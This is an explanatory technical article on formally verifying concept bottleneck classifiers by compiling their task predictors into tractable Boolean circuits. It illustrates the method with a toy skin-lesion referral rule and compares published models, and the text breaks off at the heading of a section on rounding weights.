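# Formally verifying concept-based neural classifiers with tractable circuits

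## The classifier, the circuit and what a check can prove

A concept-based classifier is a machine-learning model that works in two steps. A neural network first estimates whether an input, such as a photograph, has certain properties that people can name. A second component then predicts a class from those properties alone. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a stated requirement, rather than testing it on examples. For an ordinary image classifier, the requirement itself is hard to state. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of a vehicle's module for telling humans from other objects, and leaves open how to specify it precisely. With nameable properties, some requirements can be written in one line. If an engineer also translates the second component into a logical circuit with the right structure, a computer can check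 those requirements for every combination of properties.

Researchers have mostly built the parts of this method separately. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) compiles small networks into circuits and analyses them exactly, but the inputs are pixels rather than concepts. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) verifies learned rules over concepts without compiling them into such circuits. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) attaches a compiled circuit to neural networks and verifies the combined system, with logical constraints given in advance.

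### From image to concepts to class

The standard architecture is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), named in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020). A CBM has a concept encoder g, which maps an input x to values for a fixed list of concepts, and a task predictor f, which maps those values to a class. The prediction is f(g(x)). The concept values are called a bottleneck because f receives information about x only through them.

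Koh and colleagues graded the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays from 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and joint-space narrowing, and identified 200 bird species from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour. Training requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the class. The restriction had little effect on accuracy. On the birds, their best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of test images, compared with 17.5% for a standard network, and on the x-rays the best bottleneck models had a slightly lower error than the standard one. Concept accuracy, which they measured separately, was also high, with about 3% of the bird attributes predicted wrongly.

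The concepts that g passes to f can be soft or hard. Soft concepts are probabilities, such as 0.8 for "irregular border", while hard concepts are either 0 or 1. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes the usual way to convert soft concepts to hard ones, which is to apply a threshold to independent concepts and pick the most probable option where concepts exclude each other. Soft models are more common because they tend to predict better, though part of the gain can come from leakage, which is information in a concept's value beyond what its name conveys. (Hard concepts can leak as well, according to *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024).) Hard concepts are attractive for verification because, with k of them and a yes-or-no output, f is a Boolean function, a table with 2^k rows and a 0 or 1 in each.

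A small example will serve throughout. Suppose a model refers a skin lesion to a specialist if

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52,

where A stands for asymmetry, B for an irregular border and C for uniform colour, each 0 or 1. The weights and the threshold belong to a neuron in Shi and colleagues' paper, where the inputs have no meaning beyond their letters. The lesion names are illustrative, and the rule has no clinical standing.

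| A (asymmetry) | B (irregular border) | C (uniform colour) | Score | Refer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | yes |

Although its weights are real-valued, the model computes a simple function, the majority vote of A, B and not-C. It refers a lesion when at least two of the three warning signs (asymmetry, irregular border, non-uniform colour) are present.

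The table describes only the hard version. If the encoder outputs 0.4 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.6 for C, the hard version rounds these to 0, 1 and 1, gives the lesion a score of −0.10 and does not refer it. The same formula applied to the unrounded probabilities gives about 0.69, which is above the threshold. A proof about the eight rows therefore does not apply to a soft model with the same weights.

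### Circuits that make questions cheap

With three concepts, anyone can check a requirement by reading the eight rows of a truth table. A predictor over 112 bird attributes has 2^112 rows, roughly 5 × 10^33, which is too many for any computer to list. Knowledge compilation avoids the list. The engineer translates f once into a circuit whose structure makes certain questions easy to answer, then uses that circuit to answer many of them. The translation may take a lot of computation. Darwiche and Marquis (2011), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, explain that the aim is to move as much computation as possible into this offline phase, so that the work is spread over all later queries. A circuit is "tractable" for a question if the answer takes time polynomial in the circuit's size, but for some functions the circuit is so large that answering can still take too long.

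The circuits consist of AND gates, OR gates and negations, with negation applied only to input variables. Conditions on how the gates are combined make the standard questions about a circuit easier to answer, while the restriction on negation alone makes none of them easy.

A circuit is decomposable if the inputs of each AND gate share no variables. The circuit ¬C ∧ (A ∨ B) is decomposable, since one side contains only C and the other only A and B. We can determine whether its AND gate can output 1 by checking each side separately, because the value of C doesn't restrict the values of A and B. The circuit A ∧ ¬A is not decomposable, and checking its sides separately gives the wrong answer, because either side can be 1 but never both together. In a decomposable circuit, a single pass from the inputs upwards determines whether any assignment makes the circuit output 1.

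OR gates must also be deterministic, which means that at most one input is 1 at a time. A ∨ B violates this condition when A and B are both 1. The circuit A ∨ (¬A ∧ B) computes the same function and satisfies it. Determinism makes it possible to count satisfying assignments by adding the counts for an OR gate's inputs. Of the four assignments to A and B, two make A true and two make B true, so adding the counts for A ∨ B gives four, because the assignment with both true is counted twice. The deterministic circuit gives the correct count of 2 + 1 = 3.

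The remaining condition, smoothness, requires all inputs of an OR gate to contain the same variables. The counting procedure in *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits* (Darwiche, 2022) puts a 1 on every variable and every negated variable, multiplies at AND gates and adds at OR gates. On A ∨ (¬A ∧ B) this yields 1 + 1 = 2, one too few, because the left branch doesn't contain B and is counted only once, although B may be either 0 or 1. Padding that branch with B ∨ ¬B, which is always true, gives [A ∧ (B ∨ ¬B)] ∨ (¬A ∧ B), and the procedure returns 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3. Such padding takes at most quadratic time, so smoothness is easier to achieve than the other two conditions. Darwiche and Marquis note that decomposability is hard to ensure, and that determinism is hard to ensure without losing decomposability.

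Shi and colleagues give the formula [¬C ∧ (A ∨ B)] ∨ [C ∧ A ∧ B] for the referral rule. With the padded circuit in place of A ∨ B, every condition holds. The left branch contributes 1 × 3 to the count and the right branch contributes 1, for a total of four, which matches the four referrals in the table. A decomposable and deterministic circuit like this is called a d-DNNF, for deterministic decomposable negation normal form.

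### Consistency, equivalence and conditional queries

Engineers usually want to know whether a compiled predictor satisfies a rule for every combination of concept values, which is called the consistency question. For example, the predictor provably satisfies the rule "never refer a lesion that is symmetric and uniform in colour", because setting A to 0 and C to 1 makes both branches of the circuit 0 whatever B is. It breaks the stricter rule "never refer a lesion of uniform colour" when A = B = C = 1, and the check returns this case as a counterexample.

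Debot and colleagues give a requirement of the same form, that a model should never predict "apple" when the concept "blue" is active. On a dataset of celebrity faces, they verified that the learned rules never assign wavy hair to a bald person. Their simple checker runs through concept assignments, which is practical for a dozen concepts but infeasible for a hundred. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) extends the idea to rules that also link concepts to each other, for example that "black wings" excludes both "white wings" and the class "pigeon".

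Two predictors are equivalent if they are the same function. The question of equivalence comes up whenever someone rounds a model's weights, retrains it or compresses it. Shi and colleagues also write their neuron with whole-number weights, as A + B − C ≥ 1, and comparing all eight rows confirms that the function is unchanged. Rounding only the threshold, from 0.52 to 1, does change the function, because a lesion with an irregular border and no other concept present scores 0.95 and is no longer referred. Testing equivalence requires a more structured circuit than testing consistency. Darwiche and Marquis know of no deterministic polynomial-time equivalence test for d-DNNF circuits, but one exists for ordered binary decision diagrams (OBDDs), a stricter form that examines variables in one fixed order.

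A conditional query returns a probability, such as the probability that a lesion is uniform in colour given that the model referred it. If all eight rows are equally likely, the answer is one in four, since C is 1 in one of the four referrals. If instead 80% of lesions are uniform in colour, independently of A and B, each of which is present half the time, the answer rises to four in seven, about 57%. The circuit gives exact answers, but only for a distribution that someone has to supply or learn. The method also works for far more than three variables. Shi and colleagues computed, for each pixel of a 16 × 16 image, the probability that it is white given that their network outputs "1". A direct calculation would have required going through 2^256 images, but on the compiled circuit the computation took time linear in the circuit's size.

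### What a proof covers

The usual alternative to formal verification is a test set, which estimates how often a classifier errs on inputs like those in the set. This estimate is useful, and no circuit provides it. But a test set can prove a universal rule only if it contains every case. If lesions with A = B = C = 1 make up one in a thousand, a random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing none, and the false rule "never refer a lesion of uniform colour" would then hold for every lesion in the sample.

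Shi and colleagues measured this gap. They trained two networks of the same design to tell a handwritten 1 from a 2, with test accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%. From the compiled circuits, they then computed the minimum number of pixel flips needed to change the classification, averaged over all possible images. The average was 11.77 for one network and 3.62 for the other. Most possible images are noise that no scanner would produce, so these averages overstate the practical difference; on the actual test images they were 4.47 and 2.61. Even so, the difference would have been hard to infer from accuracy alone. In a related experiment, a network that separated 0 from 1 with 98.74% accuracy classified an image as 0 whenever three particular pixels were white. The researchers could therefore fill in the rest to look like a 1 and still get the answer 0.

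A proof has different limits, which depend on the claim it supports. One version of the rule about symmetric, uniformly coloured lesions is a claim about the task predictor: f outputs "no referral" for every combination of concept values with A = 0 and C = 1. The circuit check proves this completely. With hard concepts, the proof even covers every image the model will receive, as Debot and colleagues point out for their own method, because g must output one of the eight rows for any image. But the proof applies only to the concept values that the encoder outputs.

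A claim about g and f together, such as that no change to a given photograph smaller than some bound ε alters the referral, depends on the pixels. The circuit for f cannot verify this claim alone, because a faint change in the image may make the encoder flip A from 0 to 1, and f then correctly applies its rule to a different row. Manginas and colleagues address such claims by treating the network and the circuit as one computation and bounding its output over all images within ε of the original. In their driving example, one network detects red lights and cars ahead in a dashcam image, another uses the same image to choose between braking and accelerating, and the circuit computes the probability that the choice respects the constraints. The image passes if that probability stays above one half for every image within ε of it. The guarantee covers infinitely many inputs, but only those around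 one image at a time, and because the bounds are approximate, the method can fail to certify a safe image.

A clinic would care about the claim that the model never refers a lesion that really is symmetric and uniform in colour. Suppose such a lesion has an irregular border, so that its true row is 0, 1, 1, and the encoder wrongly reports asymmetry. The predictor then receives 1, 1, 1 and refers the lesion. The predictor's proof remains valid, but the clinic's rule is broken. Proving robustness around the photograph as well would not help, because the encoder may misread every nearby image in the same way.

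Formal methods typically express this dependence as an assumption about the environment. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) describes verification as showing that a model M satisfies a property P, often with an explicit specification of the environment E in which M operates. For a CBM, the assumption that g reads the concepts correctly belongs in E, and the circuit provides no evidence for it. Hardware verification has had the same limit for decades. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) notes that a proof about a chip design helps only to the extent that the design represents the manufactured chip.

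Evidence that g reads concepts correctly has to come from data. Koh and colleagues estimate the match between predicted and true concepts by accuracy on held-out examples, but they warn that a skewed validation set can give high scores to an encoder that relies on spurious correlations. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues make the stronger claim that learned concepts do not, in general, align with the human concepts they are named after. One response is to tie each concept to a region of the image, as *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does for medical images, so that a person can see whether "irregular border" depends on the border. That paper uses "verifiable" to mean open to inspection, which is useful to a clinician but is an empirical check on particular images, not a proof.

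## Choosing a task predictor that can be compiled

A task predictor must compute a Boolean function to be compiled into a Boolean circuit, and the predictors in many published concept bottleneck models do not. Predictors that meet this requirement differ in how large their circuits can become and how much accuracy they lose.

### What thresholding changes

A predictor on soft concepts has infinitely many possible inputs, so it has no truth table. A circuit built from its weights describes the predictor only on inputs where every concept is exactly 0 or 1, and a trained encoder almost never outputs those values.

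This gap breaks the proven rule that the model never refers a lesion that is symmetric and uniform in colour. The lesion with concept probabilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6 is symmetric and uniform in colour once the concepts are rounded, yet the soft model refers it. The rule also fails when probabilities are calculated exactly. If the three concepts are independent, the probability that the lesion has at least two of the three warning signs is 0.592, so a model that refers whenever this probability exceeds one half would refer it too.

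Thresholding the concepts solves the problem by replacing the original model with a different, rounded one. Properties proved using the circuit hold for the rounded model but may not hold for the original. The rounded model should therefore be deployed, and any accuracy figure quoted with the proof should be measured on it.

Concept bottleneck models are often less accurate with hard concepts than with soft ones. *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained each way. With hard concepts, accuracy falls from 75.2% to 63.6% on the 200 bird species of CUB, from 88.8% to 83.0% on AwA2, a set of animal photographs, and from 55.4% to 47.4% on CIFAR100, a set of small images in 100 classes. These hard models used hard concepts during training. Rounding the concepts of a finished soft model could lower accuracy further, because its predictor has never received rounded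 inputs. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from leakage, which users would not want to keep if they need the concepts to match their names.

### Linear layers, trees and ordinary networks

The most common task predictor is a linear layer, which gives each class a weighted sum of the concepts. With hard concepts and a threshold, the layer is a Boolean function, and Shi and colleagues give two bounds on the size of its OBDD. For arbitrary real weights on n concepts, the bound is on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes, or about 7 × 10^16 for 112 bird attributes. For whole-number weights, it is on the order of nW, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. With 112 weights between −100 and 100, this is a few million at most. An engineer can convert real weights to whole numbers by multiplying them by a constant and dropping the decimals. If this changes the function,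 the truncated model is again the one to deploy.

Choosing among many classes takes more work because the layer picks the class with the highest score, and each comparison between two classes is a separate linear threshold. With 200 species, "the model predicts this species" is a conjunction of 199 thresholds.

A worse limitation of linear layers is that they cannot represent some simple functions. In the MNIST addition task, the input is a pair of handwritten digits, the 20 concepts record which digit each image contains, and the class is the sum. No linear threshold on these concepts can recognise "the sum is 1". Let a₀ and a₁ be the weights for a 0 or a 1 in the first image, b₀ and b₁ the weights for the second, and T the threshold. The pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) must reach the threshold, so a₀ + b₁ ≥ T and a₁ + b₀ ≥ T. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) must fall below it, so a₀ + b₀ < T and a₁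 + b₁ < T. The first two inequalities imply that the four weights sum to at least 2T, but the other two imply that they sum to less than 2T, which is a contradiction.

Debot and colleagues trained several predictors on hard concepts (probabilities rounded to 0 or 1 at a 50% threshold) and compared them with a network that uses no concepts. Their own model, the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR), chooses among learned logic rules.

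| Task predictor | What it compiles to | MNIST addition | CelebA | CUB (10 species) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | an OBDD for each threshold | 0.00 | 49.02 | 50.60 |
| Decision tree | a d-DNNF about as large as the tree | 96.73 | 49.60 | 51.83 |
| Multilayer network | no direct translation | 97.41 | 50.29 | 55.83 |
| CMR | a d-DNNF, if the choice of rule is a free variable | 97.25 | 63.17 | 60.07 |
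| Black box, no concepts | nothing over concepts | 83.26 | 65.33 | 64.07 |

The MNIST and CelebA columns give the percentage of examples for which the model gets every label right. The labels for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, are black hair, wavy hair and male. The CUB column gives the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones. Random guessing would give 50. The CUB results cover only ten species, so they are not comparable with the 200-species accuracies from Vemuri and colleagues.

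A decision tree is the easiest predictor to compile, because its circuit can be read off the tree. Each path from the root to a "yes" leaf is a conjunction of concept values. Any two paths diverge at some test, so they cannot both be true, which makes the OR over them deterministic. There is no need to test a yes-or-no concept twice on one path, so the conjunctions are decomposable. A tree for the lesion rule has three "refer" paths, A ∧ B, A ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬C and ¬A ∧ B ∧ ¬C, which cover the rule's 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 "refer" rows in the truth table. However, trees are not differentiable, so gradient descent cannot train the encoder and the tree together. For MNIST addition and CelebA, Debot and colleagues first trained a model with a multilayer network as predictor and then fitted the tree to its concept predictions.

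On MNIST addition, the tree does almost as well as the multilayer network. On CelebA, the linear layer, the tree and the network all score around 50, about 15 points below the black box. This gap probably comes from the concepts, so a better predictor over the same concepts would be unlikely to close it. Debot and colleagues classify CelebA's concept set as incomplete, meaning it omits image information that is useful for the task.

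A multilayer network on hard concepts also computes a Boolean function once its output is rounded, but its neurons pass real numbers to each other, so it cannot be compiled one neuron at a time. The method of Shi and colleagues requires step activations, so every neuron outputs 0 or 1. It compiles each neuron separately and connects the resulting circuits the way the network connects its neurons. The combined circuit may not be tractable even if its parts are, in which case it needs to be compiled again. Step activations also make training harder, because their gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent needs a nonzero gradient to update the weights.

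### Learned logic gates

Vemuri and colleagues' model, LogicCBM, places a layer of logic neurons between the concepts and a linear class layer to express relations that a weighted sum cannot. For example, an arctic fox's fur is either white or brown depending on its surroundings, which is an "exclusive or" (XOR). Each neuron takes two concepts and evaluates all 16 two-input logic gates in a fuzzy form that accepts any number from 0 to 1. The fuzzy XOR of a and b, for instance, is a + b − 2ab, which agrees with ordinary XOR when both inputs are 0 or 1 and has a usable slope in between. During training the neuron learns a weight for each gate, and its output is the largest of the 16 weighted values. Learned pairs of concepts were no better than random ones, so the final model uses random pairs.

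LogicCBM reaches 81.1% accuracy on CUB, 90.0% on AwA2 and 68.5% on CIFAR100, all higher than the soft linear model. Its accuracy on CUB drops to 63.3% when it uses only the eight simplest gates. On SUN, a scene dataset with over 500 classes, LogicCBM and the soft linear model tie at about 85%.

LogicCBM uses logic gates, but its trained neurons are not Boolean functions, even when their input concepts are rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron gives XOR a weight of 0.6 and AND a weight of 0.3. When both concepts are 1, XOR yields 0 and AND yields 1, so the neuron outputs 0.3. Keeping only the gate with the largest weight would change this output to 0. An exact translation would have to treat each neuron as a table of four real numbers, one for each combination of its two concepts, and compare sums of these numbers across classes. The size bounds for linear layers do not apply to those sums,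 because different neurons can share a concept. An engineer could instead keep only the top gate in each neuron, retrain the linear layer on the gates' 0/1 outputs, and measure the resulting accuracy.

The accuracies above are for the fuzzy model. Another experiment suggests that a hardened version could do much worse. When Vemuri and colleagues trained LogicCBM directly on CUB's annotated concepts, with no image network, it reached 64%, compared with 81% on concepts estimated from photographs. Correct concepts should work better than estimates, so the 81% may be partly due to leakage, or the annotations may be noisy. The two set-ups differ too much to tell.

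Hardening is simpler when the class is the output of a gate. Vemuri and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, CLEVR-Logic, in which a formula over the objects in a scene defines each class, such as "either a sphere or a cone, but not both". Their model for this dataset had two layers of 15 logic neurons and no linear layer. In the three cases they list, it learned exactly the formula that had generated the images, with no errors. Such a formula is ready to compile, though the scenes are far cleaner than photographs.

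Logic gate networks remove the real-valued parts. Binary inputs pass through layers of two-input gates, whose connections are chosen at random and stay fixed. Training uses a weighted mixture of the 16 possible two-input gates at each position, and hardening replaces each mixture with a single gate. Each class has its own block of output gates, and the network predicts the class whose block contains the most 1s. The hardened network is a Boolean circuit, but it is generally not tractable, because different gates can depend on the same inputs, which violates decomposability.

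*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu et al., 2025) checks such networks with a SAT solver, a program that searches for an assignment that makes a formula true. It verifies two properties, both about pairs of inputs. Global fairness requires that two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, receive the same class whenever the network's confidence in at least one of the two predictions exceeds a threshold κ. Confidence is the winning class's share of all the 1s in the output layer. Global robustness requires the same for two inputs whose numerical features each differ by at most ε steps on a coarse scale and whose other features are identical.

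The encoding contains two copies of the network, one for each person. It requires that the two inputs are valid and similar, that the first prediction has a confidence above κ, and that the two predictions differ. Sorting circuits order the output bits of each class so that the formula can compare counts. If the solver proves that no assignment satisfies the formula, the property holds for every possible pair of people. Any satisfying assignment it finds is a counterexample.

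Kresse and colleagues tested networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on five datasets about people, ranging from 1,000 credit applicants (German Credit) to 195,665 census respondents. Single fairness queries on two example networks took less than 10 seconds. To find the lowest κ at which a network is fair, they ran repeated queries with a limit of 8 hours. These searches finished for gender and ethnicity on every dataset except German Credit, where only one network with more than 100 gates per layer finished, and only for gender. Solving time depended strongly on the number of output gates and much less on the earlier layers. However, adding output gates also improved accuracy most. On the Adult income dataset, a network with 300 output gates reached 83.4% accuracy, against 82.6% when the extra gates went into the earlier layers.

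A proof of this kind can be vacuous. On the Adult dataset, when numerical features may differ by four or five steps, robustness holds only above a confidence level that no input reaches. Kresse and colleagues looked for such cases by checking whether any input reaches the reported threshold. The same check is sensible for any property that applies only when the model is confident.

The inputs in these experiments are raw table entries, such as a person's age group, with no concept encoder. The method only needs binary inputs, so hard concepts could replace the table entries, but Kresse and colleagues did not try this. Their approach also needs a new solver run for each query, such as each new value of κ, whereas a compiled circuit could be reused.

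### A memory of rules

Another approach is to learn explicit rules. The Deep Concept Reasoner, from *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023), uses a neural network to compute a logic rule for each input and evaluates that rule on the concepts' truth values. A person can read the rule behind any one prediction. But Debot and colleagues point out that the next input may produce a different rule, so nobody can inspect or verify the model's overall behaviour in advance.

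CMR fixes the set of rules. Each rule is a conjunction in which every concept has one of three roles: positive (the concept must be present), negative (it must be absent) or irrelevant. In the lesion example, the rule A ∧ ¬C makes asymmetry positive, uniform colour negative and border irrelevant. The model stores its rules as vectors, and a small network decodes each vector into a role for every concept. After training, the model permanently assigns each concept its most probable role in each rule, so each vector stands for exactly one rule.

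To make a prediction, the encoder estimates the concepts, and a second neural network, the selector, assigns a probability to each rule in the memory. CMR evaluates the rules on the concepts and averages the results using the selector's probabilities. The encoder, selector and rules are trained together. The training objective rewards correct concepts and classes. For positive examples, an extra term favours rules that resemble the example's concepts. A positive or negative role that matches the example gets full credit for its concept, an irrelevant role gets half, and a mismatch gets none. A concept's role in a rule should therefore become positive if the concept is present in every positive example that uses the rule, and irrelevant if its presence varies.

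If s is the number of the selected rule and R₁ to Rₙ are the rules, the behaviour of the whole predictor fits into one global formula:

y ⇔ (s = 1 ∧ R₁) ∨ (s = 2 ∧ R₂) ∨ … ∨ (s = n ∧ Rₙ)

In the table above, CMR matches the multilayer network on MNIST addition and clearly beats the black box. Its lead over the other concept-based predictors is largest on CelebA, where it scores 63.17, compared with 49.02 for the linear layer and 65.33 for the black box. On CUB, it scores about 9 points above the linear layer and 4 below the black box. An ensemble of boosted trees, which the table omits, scored higher than CMR on CUB, with 62.97.

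The advantage on CelebA arises because the selector takes image features as input as well as the concepts, so information can reach the prediction without passing through the bottleneck. In MNIST addition, where the concepts are complete, Debot and colleagues gave the selector only the predicted concepts, and accuracy remained high.

### Verifying the rules while the selector stays free

Debot and colleagues do not use knowledge compilation, but it follows from the definitions that their global formula already has the structure of a d-DNNF. Take s to be a single variable with n possible values. Two branches of the OR require different values of s, so at most one can be true, which gives determinism. Within a branch, s appears once and each concept at most once, so the conjunction is decomposable. Negation applies only to single concepts. The circuit for y = 1 therefore needs no more than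 n(k + 1) inputs for n rules and k concepts, and padding the irrelevant concepts makes it smooth. The case y = 0 is no harder, because the negation of a rule can also be written deterministically. The negation of A ∧ B, for example, is ¬A ∨ (A ∧ ¬B). (Neural probabilistic circuits skip the translation as well, by using a probabilistic circuit as the task predictor from the start.)

Suppose the lesion model has three rules: A ∧ B, A ∧ ¬C and B ∧ ¬C. Each is true in two of the eight rows, so 6 of the 24 combinations of selected rule and concept values lead to a referral. The requirement "never refer a symmetric lesion of uniform colour" can be checked by setting A to 0 and C to 1. This makes all three rules false, so the model does not refer the lesion, whichever rule the selector picks. The check takes one pass over the rules and does not require listing concept assignments.

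The selector is a neural network that takes the image as input, and the circuit doesn't describe it. The formula leaves s free, so any rule may be selected for any concept values. A property that holds under this assumption holds for every input. The guarantee still holds when CMR averages the rules' outputs, as long as the concepts are hard, because the average can exceed one half only if at least one rule outputs 1, and can fall below one half only if at least one outputs 0. The formula therefore allows every prediction the deployed model can make.

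Leaving the selector free can make a check fail even when the trained classifier meets the requirement. For example, the requirement "always refer a lesion that is asymmetric and has an irregular border" fails because for A = B = C = 1 the selector might pick A ∧ ¬C, which is false, so the lesion would not be referred. The trained selector may never do this on a real photograph, but the formula cannot rule it out. A passed check is therefore conclusive, but a failed one calls for further examination of the selector.

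Debot and colleagues ran two checks with their simple model checker. On MNIST addition, they verified that CMR never predicts a sum when it has read two different digits in the same image. This is easy to confirm by eye because the learned rules are exactly the correct ones. For every pair of digits with the right sum, one rule requires those two concepts and forbids the other 18. On a version of CelebA with 12 concepts, they checked that a bald person never has wavy hair.

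The CelebA result, that CMR never predicts wavy hair for a bald person, holds only if we assume the encoder never outputs "bald" and "blond hair" together. Two of the three rules for wavy hair require that the person is not bald, but the third requires all 12 concepts, including both "bald" and "blond hair". Debot and colleagues count this rule as always false because nobody is both, but the encoder estimates each concept separately and could in principle output both. If it output all 12 and the selector chose this rule, CMR would predict wavy hair for a bald person. An engineer can enforce the assumption when rounding the concepts.

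The same rulebook has another consequence, which Debot and colleagues do not discuss. Setting aside the rule that requires all 12 concepts, both rules for "male" require the person to be neither bald nor blond. By the reasoning that verified the wavy-hair property, CMR provably never classifies a bald person as male. This is a good argument for predictors that people can inspect, because nobody would write this behavior down as a requirement and a test set with few bald faces might barely reveal it, but anyone who reads the rules can find it quickly.

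### When the rules say nothing

Debot and colleagues prove that CMR is a universal binary classifier, meaning that, whatever concepts it uses, it can match the accuracy of any neural network. Their proof uses three rules. The first makes every concept irrelevant and is always true, the second requires all concepts to be present, and the third requires all of them to be absent. To predict "yes", the selector picks the first rule. To predict "no", it picks a rule that is false, which is the second if some concept is absent and the third if all are present. The selector therefore makes the entire decision, as Debot and colleagues acknowledge.

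This is the worst case for verification because the three trivial rules allow both answers for every combination of concepts, so no requirement that links the class to the concepts can pass. The check is not misleading, since it reports a counterexample every time, but nothing useful about the model can be proved, even if its accuracy is excellent.

CMR can learn such rules. When Debot and colleagues reduced CelebA to one concept, "5 o'clock shadow", the rules for each label were the empty rule, the concept and its negation, which are the three rules of the proof. Accuracy stayed high however many concepts they removed, so it cannot be used to detect such rules.

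The 12-concept rulebook is only partly better. Of the two remaining rules for "male", one is a stricter version of the other, so they imply only that a person classified as male is neither bald nor blond. For anyone who is neither, the selector can produce "yes" by choosing the looser rule or "no" by choosing the stricter one, which constrains all 12 concepts. The training term that favours representative rules makes this less likely but does not prevent it. Before relying on a verified CMR, an engineer should therefore count the concept combinations for which the rules allow both answers. For "male", these are the combinations without "bald" and "blond hair", which make up a quarter of the total but probably include most of the faces in the dataset.

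A stricter remedy is to give the selector only hard concepts and build it from a tree or another compilable component. The selector then becomes part of the circuit, and the false alarms disappear. But the model would depend only on the concepts, so on CelebA it would probably fall to the roughly 50% that the other bottleneck predictors reach.

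## Compiling the task predictor into a Boolean circuit

Compilation starts with a single linear unit, which compares a weighted sum to a threshold, as the lesion rule does. Good general methods exist for compiling single units, but a multilayer network with step activations contains many units, and combining their circuits can fail even when each circuit is small.

### A decision diagram for one unit

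An OBDD is like a flowchart in which each node tests one variable and has one branch for 0 and one for 1. All paths test the variables in the same order and end at the answer 0 or 1. To build an OBDD for a linear unit, the compiler sets the inputs one at a time in this order and tracks the remaining threshold, which is the amount the unset inputs must still add up to. Nothing else about the earlier inputs affects the output, so partial assignments with the same remaining threshold can share a node.

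The whole-number lesion rule, A + B − C ≥ 1, is small enough to compile by hand, in the order A, B, C. The starting threshold is 1. B − C must reach 1 if A is 0, or 0 if A is 1, so B needs two nodes. Fixing B leaves a remaining threshold of 1, 0 or −1 for −C. Since −C is either 0 or −1, the rule always fails when the remaining threshold is 1 and always holds when it is −1. C needs to be tested only when the remaining threshold is 0, and both B nodes can lead to that test. In the table below, the subscript of each node is its remaining threshold.

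| Node | Condition still to meet | If the concept is 0 | If the concept is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | A + B − C ≥ 1 | go to B₁ | go to B₀ |
| B₁ | B − C ≥ 1 | answer 0 | go to C₀ |
| B₀ | B − C ≥ 0 | go to C₀ | answer 1 |
| C₀ | −C ≥ 0 | answer 1 | answer 0 |

The diagram has one decision node for A, two for B and one shared node for C. A decision tree for the same rule tests C in two places, because branches of a tree cannot rejoin. Sharing saves only one node here, but without it, a larger diagram with thousands of nodes could need more nodes than any computer can store.

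Each node translates directly into gates. A node that tests X and leads to f₁ or f₀ becomes (X ∧ f₁) ∨ (¬X ∧ f₀). Applied from the bottom up, this gives

[A ∧ (B ∨ (¬B ∧ ¬C))] ∨ [¬A ∧ B ∧ ¬C].

As with a decision tree, the circuit is deterministic and decomposable.

Shi and colleagues arrange the same calculation as a grid with one row per input and one column per possible remaining threshold. With whole-number weights there are at most 2W columns, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. The grid has at most 2nW cells, and filling each takes constant time, which gives the size bound on the order of nW. This bound holds for any input order. For the lesion rule, n is 3 and W is 4, so the limit is 24 cells. The hand calculation reaches six cells, and two of those drop out because their answer is already settled.

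### Real-valued weights

With the original weights of 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 and the threshold of 0.52, the same procedure produces four remaining thresholds for C (0.52, −0.43, −0.63 and −1.58), whereas the whole-number rule produced three. The term for C is either 0 or −1.05, so −0.43 and −0.63 both require C to be 0. An exact compiler has to detect that different thresholds can define the same function and merge their nodes, which gives the same four-node diagram.

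Chan and Darwiche (2012; first presented in 2003) give an exact algorithm of this kind in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*. They designed it for naive Bayes classifiers, which treat features as independent once the class is known, but Shi and colleagues note that it works for any linear unit with 0/1 inputs.

Two bounds on the number of nodes for each input limit the worst-case size of the diagram. After i inputs there are 2^i partial assignments, so the next input needs at most that many nodes. The remaining n − i inputs can produce at most 2^(n−i) different sums, and moving the threshold between two neighbouring sums doesn't change the function, so at most 2^(n−i) + 1 different functions are left. The first bound grows with i and the second shrinks, so the widest level is about halfway down, with at most about 2^(n/2) nodes. That is about a thousand nodes for 20 inputs and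 about 3 × 10^38 for 256. Compiling a linear unit is NP-hard, so a method with a much better worst case is unlikely.

Diagrams can be far smaller than either bound suggests, because their size depends on the function, not on the particular weights used to express it. *A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (2014) compares 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ ≤ 5 with 30001x₁ + 19999x₂ + 39998x₃ ≤ 50007. W is 14 for the first and 140,005 for the second, but both have the same diagram with three decision nodes. However, the paper also proves that some linear constraints have exponentially large OBDDs under every variable order. *A Lower Bound on DNNF Encodings of Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (2021) extends this result to DNNFs, which only have to be decomposable, so some units have no small circuit even of this more flexible type. These units must have very large weights, since otherwise the nW bound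 would guarantee a small OBDD.

### How rounding weights affects a proof

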